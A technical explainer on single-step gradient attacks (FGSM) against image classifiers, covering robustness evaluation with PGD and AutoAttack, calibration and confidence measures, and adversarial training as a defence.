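# Defences against single-step gradient attacks and their effect on model confidence

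## Classifiers, confidence and small changes to the input

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as cat, dog or truck. Most modern classifiers are neural networks. They output a probability along with the class, and people and other software tend to treat it as a measure of how much to trust the answer. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes to the pixels too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify an image, often with a probability close to 100%. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example, and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes one in a single step.

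The many defences against single-step gradient attacks can fall short in several ways. Some stop these attacks but not stronger ones, and some reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. A defended network may also make fewer mistakes but still assign nearly full confidence to each one. Distinguishing these outcomes requires some terminology and a few formulas.

### From scores to probabilities

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit, written zᵢ for class i. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the total:

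pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a network with three classes receives a picture of a cat.

| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3.0 | 20.09 | 84.4% |
| Dog | 1.0 | 2.72 | 11.4% |
| Truck | 0.0 | 1.00 | 4.2% |

The network classifies the picture as "cat", and its confidence, meaning the highest class probability, is 84.4%. Adding the same number to all three logits changes neither the class nor the confidence, but doubling them to 6, 2 and 0 raises the confidence to 98.0% while the class stays "cat". Two networks can therefore assign the same class to every picture and differ greatly in confidence, only because one network's logits are scaled up.

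Training works by lowering a loss, usually the cross-entropy. For a picture whose true class is t,

loss = −log pₜ = −zₜ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

In the example the loss is 0.17. If the picture had shown a truck, the loss would be 3.17. The loss never reaches zero, and Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, think this is a likely source of overconfidence. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, it can still lower the loss by making the same answers more confident.

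During training, the computer works out how the loss changes with each of the network's internal weights. The same procedure, backpropagation, also gives the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value. This is the input gradient, and it shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken to make the loss rise fastest. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it out as

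∇ₓ loss = −(1 − pₜ) ∇ₓzₜ + Σ pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ, with the sum running over the wrong classes i.

For the cat picture, the multipliers are −0.156 on the cat logit, +0.114 on the dog logit and +0.042 on the truck logit. A small step along the gradient mostly lowers the cat logit and raises the dog logit.

The formula also shows how a gradient attack can overestimate a defence's robustness. If pₜ is extremely close to 1, every multiplier is close to zero, and rounding can make the whole gradient exactly zero. A gradient attack then fails, even though damaging changes to the picture still exist. Croce and Hein found this form of gradient masking in a published defence whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the network's decisions, made the attack work again. The network's accuracy was 79.67% under their gradient attack on the unscaled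 cross-entropy and 40.22% under a broader set of attacks.

### What the attacker may change

Take a picture x that the classifier gets right. An adversarial example x′ is a valid picture that the classifier assigns to some other class and that lies within a set distance of x. That distance is the perturbation budget, ε. Most of the work on FGSM measures it in the maximum norm, which looks only at the single largest change:

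maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker may change all 3,072 values in a 32-by-32-pixel colour image at once.

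The allowed change to the input has to be small for the question to make sense. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may change every value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, and no classifier could cope with that.

Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the network. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "white-box" for an attacker with complete access, including to the architecture and parameters, who can therefore compute the network's gradients. A black-box attacker sees only the outputs. Black-box attackers usually craft adversarial examples on a substitute network and try them on the target, since many such examples transfer between networks.

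An attacker without access to a network's gradients can use those of a substitute, but the attack's success depends on how the substitute was trained. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on pictures altered by a multi-step attack, then tested it with a seven-step attack. The attack cut accuracy from 87.3% to 50.0% when it used the network's own gradients, but only to 64.2% when it used those of a separately trained copy. With gradients from a copy trained on ordinary pictures, accuracy stayed at 86.0%, so that test alone would have made the network seem almost immune.

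### PGD, AutoAttack and the two accuracies

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after a specified attack has altered them. The attack needs to be named because the same network's robust accuracy differs from one attack to another.

FGSM takes one step of size ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

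xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss at xₖ) )

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. PGD often starts from a random point inside the budget. PGD-20 means PGD with twenty steps. On the network just described, Mądry and colleagues measured 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

PGD has weaknesses of its own. Someone has to choose the step size, a poor choice makes the attack feeble, and the cross-entropy gradient can vanish as described above. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to take these choices out of the tester's hands. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

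- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy that adjusts its own step size;
- the same method on a different loss, built from ratios of logit differences, so that rescaling the logits has no effect on it;
- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's outputs and no gradients.

A picture counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran these attacks on 49 defended networks from recent papers. Accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one network, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them.

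RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists AutoAttack results for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. An undefended network has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy, while the top entry has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) averaged the results of 98 adversarially trained networks on the same track and found 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy.

AutoAttack remains the usual test of robustness. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for instance, reports AutoAttack results alongside those for FGSM, PGD-20 and PGD-100. Accuracy under AutoAttack is best read as an upper limit on a model's robust accuracy. One leaderboard entry scores 18.50% under AutoAttack but 7.40% when the attacks get extra restarts. An adaptive attack, which a tester designs for the particular defence, can lower accuracy further.

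Four collections of pictures supply nearly all the evidence:

- MNIST: small greyscale images of handwritten digits, ten classes, usual budget 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale.
- CIFAR-10: 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes of animals and vehicles, usual budget 8/255.
- CIFAR-100: pictures of the same size in 100 classes, usual budget 8/255.
- ImageNet: about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, usual budget 4/255.

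### Measuring confidence

Write p̂ for the confidence of an answer. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, use two simple averages:

confidence on errors = average of p̂ over the wrong answers

underconfidence = average of (1 − p̂) over the right answers

Ideally both would be zero. "Overconfidence" here means a high value of confidence on errors.

Calibration is a different property. A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that of 100 answers given with 80% confidence, about 80 are right. The standard summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort the n answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin Bₘ by the number of answers in it:

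ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Ten invented answers show the arithmetic. The bins are 20 points wide, and each includes its upper end.

| Bin | Confidence of right answers | Confidence of wrong answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | 58 | 52 | 55% | 50% | 5 × 0.2 = 1 |
| 60–80% | 70, 75 | 65 | 70% | 66.7% | 3.3 × 0.3 = 1 |
| 80–100% | 88, 95, 98 | 92, 97 | 94% | 60% | 34 × 0.5 = 17 |

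The expected calibration error (ECE) is 1 + 1 + 17 = 19%. Average confidence on errors is 76.5%, from individual values of 52%, 65%, 92% and 97%. Underconfidence is 19.3%.

An average can hide one very bad bin. Where that matters, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends the maximum calibration error, which is the largest single gap, here 34 points. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins, and using ten instead of five raises it from 19% to 26.4% for these same ten answers. This choice usually has less effect with thousands of answers, but *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) still describes binned estimates as highly sensitive to it.

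A classifier can have a low ECE without being useful. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) notes that always predicting the base rates is enough. With ten equally common classes, a program that gives every class 10% for every picture is right a tenth of the time, so its ECE is zero.

The last measure asks whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Pick a threshold, accept every answer above it, and note what share of the right answers and what share of the wrong answers get through. Lowering the threshold from 100% to 0% traces out the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve, the AUROC, has a convenient equivalent:

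AUROC = P(p̂ of a random right answer > p̂ of a random wrong answer) + ½ P(the two are equal)

An AUROC of 1 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 is chance level. The ten answers above form 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 14 of them, so the AUROC is 0.58. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a network that gives all its wrong answers 98% confidence and all its right answers 99% has a perfect AUROC, even though it is far too confident in its wrong answers.

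### Good calibration with confident errors

A short identity connects several of these quantities:

average confidence − accuracy = (error rate × confidence on errors) − (accuracy × underconfidence)

Grabinski and colleagues point out that the ECE is at least the absolute value of the right-hand side. But the two terms on that side can cancel, so a low ECE does not limit how confident a model can be in its wrong predictions.

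A network that gives 1,000 answers, each with 95% confidence, and gets 950 right is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But its confidence on errors is 95%, and its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. If a second network gets the same 950 right with 80% confidence and the other 50 wrong with 40% confidence, it has a poor ECE of 21%. However, its confidence on errors is only 40%, and a threshold at 60% would catch every mistake. The second network is therefore better for a system that hands doubtful cases to a person, despite its worse calibration.

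Under a strong attack the ECE changes its meaning altogether. If the attack makes every answer wrong, then acc(Bₘ) is zero in every bin and the formula reduces to

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · conf(Bₘ) = average confidence

With no right answers left, that is also the confidence on errors. The ECE then adds no separate information about calibration.

Real attacks on undefended networks come close to this limit. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which introduced FGSM, reports a test in which a network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked inputs with an average confidence of 97.6%. By the identity above, its ECE on all the attacked inputs was at least 76%, whatever its confidence on those it classified correctly.

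ECE can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a network that is always wrong look better than one that is mostly right. A network that is wrong on every attacked picture with 15% confidence has an ECE of 15%. Guo and colleagues measured a slightly worse ECE, 16.53%, for an ordinary 110-layer network on unaltered CIFAR-100 pictures, although such a network classifies most of them correctly. Grabinski and colleagues therefore warn that ECE values are hard to interpret when accuracy is below 50%, as robust accuracy very often is.

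### Temperature scaling

The most common fix for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax. A T above 1 softens the probabilities and a T below 1 sharpens them. In the cat example, T = 2 lowers the confidence from 84.4% to 62.9%, and T = 0.5 raises it to 98.0%. Temperature scaling never changes the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property.

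To choose T, engineers take labelled pictures that the network did not train on and pick the value that gives the lowest cross-entropy on them. This takes a fraction of a second. Using this method on the 110-layer network, Guo and colleagues cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% on CIFAR-100 and from 4.6% to 0.83% on CIFAR-10.

Fitting the temperature T can go wrong if the network classifies every picture in the calibration set correctly. Mattei and Loureiro show that the loss then keeps falling as T approaches zero, so the procedure pushes every answer towards 100% confidence. This usually means the calibration set was too small, and a simple precaution is to forbid any T below 1.

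A temperature T fitted to clean pictures may do little for attacked ones. Guo and colleagues assume that the pictures used to fit T come from the same distribution as those the network later classifies, and an attacker sets out to break that assumption. Calibration tends to suffer when the data change, even without an attacker. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison from 2019 in which both accuracy and calibration deteriorated under such shifts.

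Raising the temperature T can also make a defence look better than it is. As T grows, every confidence approaches 1/K, where K is the number of classes. If an attack reduces a ten-class network to zero accuracy with 97% average confidence, the network's ECE on the attacked pictures is 97%. A large enough T lowers that to almost 10%, but every answer is still wrong.

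## The fast gradient sign method and why its errors are confident

Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy devised the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in 2014 as a faster replacement for earlier attacks, which ran a slow optimisation for every picture. FGSM needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. Their theory was that neural networks are easy to fool because they behave too much like linear functions. Researchers still use the attack and have argued about the theory ever since.

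### Deriving the attack

Write g for the input gradient at a picture x, and gᵢ for its entry at pixel value i. If an attacker adds a small change η, the loss becomes approximately

loss(x + η) ≈ loss(x) + Σᵢ gᵢηᵢ

The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible while no ηᵢ exceeds ε in size. One pixel's change puts no limit on another's, so the attacker can choose each separately: +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. The result is FGSM:

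x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

The predicted rise in the loss is ε Σᵢ |gᵢ|. Every pixel with a non-zero gradient changes by the full ε, however small the gradient. Most implementations then clip the pixel values so that x′ is still a valid image.

For logistic regression, this step is the worst possible change within the budget. The model separates two classes with a single logit, z = w·x + b, and gives the first class a probability of σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss depends on the picture only through z, so it rises most when z moves furthest in the wrong direction. Because z is linear in the pixels, the FGSM step moves it as far as the budget allows. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, logistic regression trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean digits and 99% after an FGSM step of ε = 0.25.

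With three or more classes, the step is only an approximation even if every logit is linear, because the gradient mixes the weights of several wrong classes and the mix changes as the image changes. In a deep network, the slopes of the logits change as well. Many networks use rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The logits are linear in the pixels as long as the same units stay active, but the slope jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, and FGSM does not account for those jumps.

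### How small changes add up to a confident error

Take a logistic regression on 28-by-28-pixel digits, 784 pixels in all, whose weights are all either +0.05 or −0.05. It classifies a picture correctly with a logit of 2, which is a confidence of 88%. An FGSM step with ε = 0.1 shifts the logit by

784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92

The logit falls to −1.92, and the model now gives the wrong class 87%. (This assumes that clipping doesn't cut any pixel's change short.)

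Random noise of the same size barely changes the model's output. If each pixel goes up or down by 0.1 at random, the 784 contributions of ±0.005 mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 0.005 × √784 = 0.14. That moves the confidence to roughly 86% or 89%. Changing the answer would take a shift more than fourteen times as large. In general, for an image with n pixel values, FGSM produces a shift √n times the typical shift from such noise. That factor is 28 here and about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture.

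This also explains why training on noisy pictures is a poor defence. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* describes a network trained with random noise of ±ε on every pixel. FGSM still fooled it on 86.2% of inputs, and the network's average confidence on those errors was 97.3%.

The example shows where the confidence comes from, too. Here is the same picture under steps of different sizes:

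| ε | Logit | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | right | 88.1% |
| 0.025 | 1.02 | right | 73.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | right | 51.0% |
| 0.10 | −1.92 | wrong | 87.2% |
| 0.15 | −3.88 | wrong | 98.0% |
| 0.25 | −7.80 | wrong | 99.96% |

An attacker who stopped just past the boundary, at an ε of about 0.051, would get a wrong answer with barely more than 50% confidence. But FGSM always takes the full step, and the part beyond the boundary makes the model more confident in the wrong answer.

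Deep networks can behave in much the same way. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* plots the ten logits of a trained network on one picture of a 4 as ε grows. The curves are nearly straight, with a few bends, and once the network switches to a wrong answer, it keeps that answer over a wide range of ε.

### The 2014 results and the RBF network

The 2014 tests covered several undefended models. Softmax regression has no hidden layer, so its logits are linear in the pixels. In a maxout network, each hidden unit outputs the largest of several linear functions of its inputs. The radial basis function (RBF) network uses distances, as explained below.

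| Data and ε | Model | Error rate under FGSM | Confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.25 | Softmax regression | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST, 0.25 | Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.1 | Convolutional maxout network | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| MNIST, 0.25 | RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

These figures are mainly of historical interest. Few people would use a maxout network today, and the CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed pictures with a different scale, so it isn't comparable with the now usual 8/255. (Adversarial training cut the maxout network's error rate sharply, though the errors that remained were still confident.)

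A unit in an RBF network stores a centre μ and responds to the distance between the picture and that centre. In its simplest form the output is

p = exp(−β ‖x − μ‖²)

This is 1 at the centre and falls towards zero in every direction. A linear output has no peak, so moving further in the right direction always makes it more extreme.

An FGSM step of 0.25 on 784 pixels can move a picture by a straight-line distance of up to 0.25 × √784 = 7. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, found a 4 and a 9 in MNIST that are only 2.83 apart. The attack therefore moves a digit far from anything in the training data, and the confidence of an RBF network, which averaged 60.6% on clean test digits, drops almost automatically.

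The highest of ten softmax probabilities can't be below 10%, so a network with a confidence of 1.2% must score each class separately, without making the scores sum to 1. Its confidence is therefore not on the same scale as that of the other models in the table, but the fall from 60.6% to 1.2% is within one model, so it is still real and very large.

*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) calls a classifier with low accuracy under FGSM "unreliable" if its confidence is also low and "misleading" if its confidence is high. By these definitions, the RBF network is unreliable and the maxout network is misleading.

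Another test from 2014 used 10,000 pictures of pure random noise, much stronger than the noise discussed above, with no attack applied. Any answer with more than 50% confidence counted as an error. A maxout network made errors on 98.35% of the pictures, with an average confidence of 92.8%. Softmax regression made errors on 59.8%, with an average confidence of 70.8%, and the RBF network made none.

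Confident errors are not inevitable, because they depend on how a model's outputs behave far from the training data. The linear explanation holds up well to the extent that it blames these errors on outputs that keep growing linearly there.

The contrast is much weaker evidence that linearity makes networks easy to fool in the first place. The RBF network still got more than half of the attacked digits wrong. It also differs from a maxout network in more than linearity. It has little capacity, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* concedes that RBF units "cannot generalize very well" because they aren't invariant to any significant transformation of the input. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tried to build deeper nonlinear models, but every one that was nonlinear enough to resist the attack had a high error rate even on its training data.

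A single gradient step may also be a weak test of such a model, because the output is nearly flat far from the centres, so the gradient there is tiny. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) tested networks whose units respond only near the training data. The networks rejected every FGSM input on MNIST once ε was large enough, but PGD still caused errors, and two of the networks made some of these errors with the highest possible confidence.

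### Variants of the single step

Three changes to the basic recipe are common.

In the random-start variant, the attacker first moves every pixel by a small amount α in a random direction, then takes a gradient step of size ε − α from there. *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (2020) says this variant was originally designed to break defences that rely on gradient masking. In a network with such a defence, the gradient at the clean picture may be useless to the attacker, while the gradient a short distance away still points towards damaging changes.

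**Least-likely class.** Plain FGSM moves away from the right answer and leaves open which wrong answer results. On ImageNet, where more than a hundred classes are breeds of dog, the result may be a trivial confusion between two breeds. The attacker can instead pick the class that the network considers least likely and lower the loss for that class:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ loss for the least likely class)

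This version doesn't need the true label. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) also tests a version that picks the target class at random.

**L2 version.** Some attackers limit the straight-line length of the change (its L2 norm) instead of the largest change to any one pixel. The best step under a linear approximation is then proportional to the gradient itself:

x′ = x + ε · g / ‖g‖₂

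It puts most of the change on the pixels with the largest gradients. Much of the theory uses this version because it is easier to analyse.

Goodfellow argues that the maximum norm suits images better than the L2 norm. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moves an MNIST digit by an L2 distance of about 4.8. A 4 with this much noise is still readable, but its L2 distance from the original is greater than that of some 9s. In the maximum norm, the noise moves the digit by at most 0.3, while the closest digits from two different classes are 0.76 apart. He also calls attacks within a fixed norm a "toy game", useful for basic research but not a model of real security problems.

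### When one step falls short of many

FGSM uses only the slope at the starting point, so it can overshoot. Suppose the logit for the right answer falls from 1 to −0.5 over the first half of the step, then a hidden unit switches on and the logit climbs back to 0.5 by the end. FGSM lands at the end, where the network is right with 62% confidence. PGD turns back when the slope reverses and stays near the low point, where the network is wrong with the same confidence.

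A larger perturbation budget, ε, doesn't necessarily make FGSM more effective. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, FGSM produced an error rate of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet for any ε between 2 and 32 levels out of 255. But repeating the least-likely-class step many times caused errors in more than 99% of cases.

How much weaker a single-step attack is than an iterative one depends on the network. If the gradient barely changes within the perturbation budget, one step does nearly as well as forty, with a fortieth of the gradient computations. The difference matters most for defended networks, because of gradient masking.

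FGSM results are also a poor guide to how networks compare under stronger attacks. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, tested all 6,466 distinct designs in a standard catalogue of small networks, each trained without any defence on three datasets. Designs that did well against FGSM on one dataset tended to do well on the others. For multi-step attacks, the correlation between datasets was close to zero or negative.

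The two kinds of attack also affect a network's confidence differently. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, took test pictures that undefended networks classified correctly, attacked them with ε = 8/255 and kept those that fooled the networks. They measured certainty by the entropy of the output, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely.

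Wrong answers after FGSM were less confident than the correct answers on the same images before the attack, while wrong answers after PGD were more confident. Entropy therefore helped to detect FGSM examples, but it did worse than guessing for PGD because it flagged the clean images as adversarial.

PGD's errors are more confident because the attack doesn't stop when the answer changes. The loss keeps rising as the probability of the true class shrinks towards zero, so the remaining steps push the network further from the truth. This confidence is largely specific to the network under attack. When Schweighofer and colleagues averaged the outputs of ten separately trained networks, the predictions were slightly less confident on the PGD examples than on the clean images.

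The FGSM result need not conflict with the 97.6% from 2014, because it compares FGSM errors with a modern network's correct answers on clean pictures, which are often close to 100% confident. An FGSM error can be less confident than those answers and still be badly overconfident. The published histograms show the direction of the shift but not the average confidence.

Results from Jung and colleagues may help explain why the two attacks differ. Across their CIFAR-10 networks, average confidence on FGSM errors rose with ε up to a point and then fell, whereas in the logistic regression above it can only rise. The linear approximation thus seems to hold for these networks at small steps but fail at larger ones, where the original gradient no longer points in the right direction.

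### Objections to the linear explanation

The 2014 argument depends on the number of pixels, n. If the weights of a linear model have average magnitude m, an FGSM step of size ε shifts the output by εmn. This shift grows with n while ε stays fixed, so with enough pixels, many invisible changes add up to a large one. Tanay and Griffin (2016) reply in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the output also grows with n, so the ratio between the shift and the output stays the same.

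To test whether extra pixels make a classifier easier to fool, they enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To make them misclassify 99% of the digits, an attacker needed an L2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly over all the pixels, both changes come to about 0.16 per pixel, so having about fifty times as many pixels did not make the classifier easier to fool.

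Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classifier with no adversarial examples. Its images are 100 by 100 pixels, with noise in the left half and a right half that is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the left half and give each of the 5,000 pixels on the right the same weight, m. Changing each of these pixels by ε shifts the logit by 5,000mε, but the logits of the two classes are 5,000m apart. An attacker therefore needs ε = 0.5 to reach the boundary, which turns the right half visibly grey.

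Their own explanation is that real pictures fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pictures. A boundary can separate the classes well on the sheet but tilt so far that it lies close to the sheet. A small step off the sheet then crosses the boundary. They found that this tilting comes from overfitting and that stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, reduces it in linear classifiers.

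The argument from dimension still holds in a narrower form. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, start from a linear function whose weights point in a random direction. The pixels' contributions to its output largely cancel, as they did for random noise, but a gradient step shifts them all in the same direction. For a picture with n pixels, a change of roughly 1/√n of the picture's length, or about 4% for 784 pixels, is then enough to flip the output's sign. This does not happen to the black-and-white classifier because its weights line up exactly with the difference between its classes. The disagreement therefore depends on how closely a trained network's weights line up with the real differences between classes.

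A series of proofs extends the argument from linear functions to networks with random weights:

- Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that one step along the gradient is enough for a wide range of two-layer networks.
- Bartlett and colleagues proved the existence of such changes for deeper networks of fixed depth, and showed that the reason is that these networks are very close to linear. If the depth grows fast enough with the number of pixels, the output becomes almost constant and the adversarial examples disappear.
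- Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the limit on width. Their proof needs the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around the picture.

All three results use the L2 step and apply to untrained networks. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves the nearly linear behaviour. The proofs therefore show that near-linearity is enough to cause failure in a large class of networks, but not why a trained image classifier fails.

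*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) raises a different objection, citing evidence that some adversarial examples violate local linearity and that less linear classifiers are no more robust. It proposes that the data contain "non-robust features", patterns that really predict the class but that a tiny change can reverse. Training only for accuracy does not stop a network from using them.

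In the main experiment, the researchers used a multi-step attack to alter each training picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the picture with that class. Nearly every label in the new training set looked wrong to a person. A new network trained on this set still classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% for normal training. The small changes must have carried real information about the classes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples are just accidents of high-dimensional arithmetic.

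Both accounts can be right, and Montanari and Wu point out that non-robust features are compatible with approximate linearity. Non-robust features explain why a trained network is sensitive to certain tiny patterns, and the nearly linear growth of the logits along those patterns explains why a full-sized step so often produces a confident mistake.

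## Training on single-step attacks

Adversarial training means training a network on attacked inputs with their correct labels. Szegedy and colleagues tried it in 2013, but their attack was too slow for large experiments. FGSM made it practical, and the 2014 paper that introduced FGSM also proposed training on it. The resulting networks resist FGSM well, but by 2017 experiments on ImageNet had shown that they are much less resistant to other attacks, including some that also take only one gradient step.

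### Training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to each picture. Mądry and colleagues write this as

min over θ of E[ max over δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

where E is the average over pictures x and their labels y. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training.

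If the worst-case cross-entropy for a picture is below log 2, about 0.69, the true class keeps more than half of the probability under every allowed change, so no attack within the budget can succeed. This guarantee depends on the true maximum loss, but an attack only finds a lower bound on it. Suppose FGSM raises the loss on a picture to 0.3, while the worst allowed change would raise it to 5. Training then proceeds as if the picture were nearly solved. This gap between the loss FGSM finds and the true maximum causes most of the problems with single-step training.

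The outer problem also looks difficult, because the worst change depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem implies that one can find the worst change, hold it fixed, and take an ordinary gradient step on the weights. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and neither condition holds for real networks. Mądry and colleagues found that this method still lowered the adversarial loss steadily with PGD as the attack.

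### One training step

FGSM training repeats five operations for each batch of pictures:

1. Run the clean pictures through the network and compute the loss.
2. Backpropagate to get the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Move every pixel by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, then clip it to the valid range.
4. Run the attacked pictures through the network with their original labels.
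5. Update the weights to lower a mix of the two losses.

The mix from 2014 is

α · loss(x) + (1 − α) · loss(x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss))

with α = 0.5. This value was a first guess that worked well enough for Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy to keep it. Mądry and colleagues train only on attacked pictures, which corresponds to α = 0. In both versions the computer makes new attacked pictures at every step, so they always target the current weights.

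The update does not account for how the attack would change with the weights, because the sign function is flat everywhere except at zero. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy also tried attacks without the sign function, which allowed training to account for this change. Training on these attacks improved accuracy on ordinary digits much less than training on sign-based attacks did, perhaps because they are easier to resist.

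FGSM training is attractive mainly because it takes less computation than PGD training. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), which applies it to models that predict the results of actions, reports that it needs twice as many backward passes as ordinary training. PGD needs one extra backward pass for each of its steps.

| Training method | Backward passes per batch |
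|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 |
| FGSM | 2 |
| PGD-7, as Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 | 8 |
| PGD-40, as they used on MNIST | 41 |

Including clean images in FGSM training doesn't increase the number of passes, because the pass that computes the input gradient also computes the weight gradient for the clean loss.

Single-step training remains in use because it takes less computation than training on PGD, a multi-step attack. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) gives PGD's heavy computation as the reason for developing single-step methods. *SORA* (2026) describes another way to reduce computation, called "free" adversarial training, which uses each backward pass to update both the attack and the weights. It repeats every batch several times so that the attack can build up.

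### What the objective does to logistic regression

For logistic regression, FGSM finds the exact worst case, so the inner problem has a closed form. With a label y of +1 or −1, the margin m = y(w·x + b) is positive when the prediction is correct, and the ordinary loss is log(1 + exp(−m)).

The FGSM step is δᵢ = −yε · sign(wᵢ), which takes ε|wᵢ| off the margin at every pixel. The total is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training therefore minimises the average of

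log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − m))

(The formula printed in the 2014 paper also multiplies the penalty by y, which is correct only for y = +1.)

This resembles L1 weight decay, a standard way to keep weights small, which minimises

log(1 + exp(−m)) + λ‖w‖₁

Adversarial training differs by putting the penalty inside the logarithm. Raising the penalty by a small amount raises the adversarial loss by σ(ε‖w‖₁ − m) times that amount, and this factor shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. In the earlier model, with 784 weights of ±0.05 and a budget of ε = 0.1, the penalty is 3.92.

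| Margin m | Confidence on the clean picture | Share of the penalty still felt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% | 87% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 48% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 11% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.2% |

Weight decay, by contrast, pushes on the weights with the same force λ in every row, however well the model does.

Adversarial training does little to limit confidence once the model withstands the attack, because the penalty's effect on the loss fades. Suppose every picture has a margin of 6. Doubling w and b doubles the margin to 12 and the penalty to 7.84, which lowers the adversarial loss from 0.118 to 0.015. Training therefore keeps scaling up the weights, as ordinary training does.

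However, the penalty persists if the model is too simple to reach large margins, and adversarial training then worsens its already poor fit.

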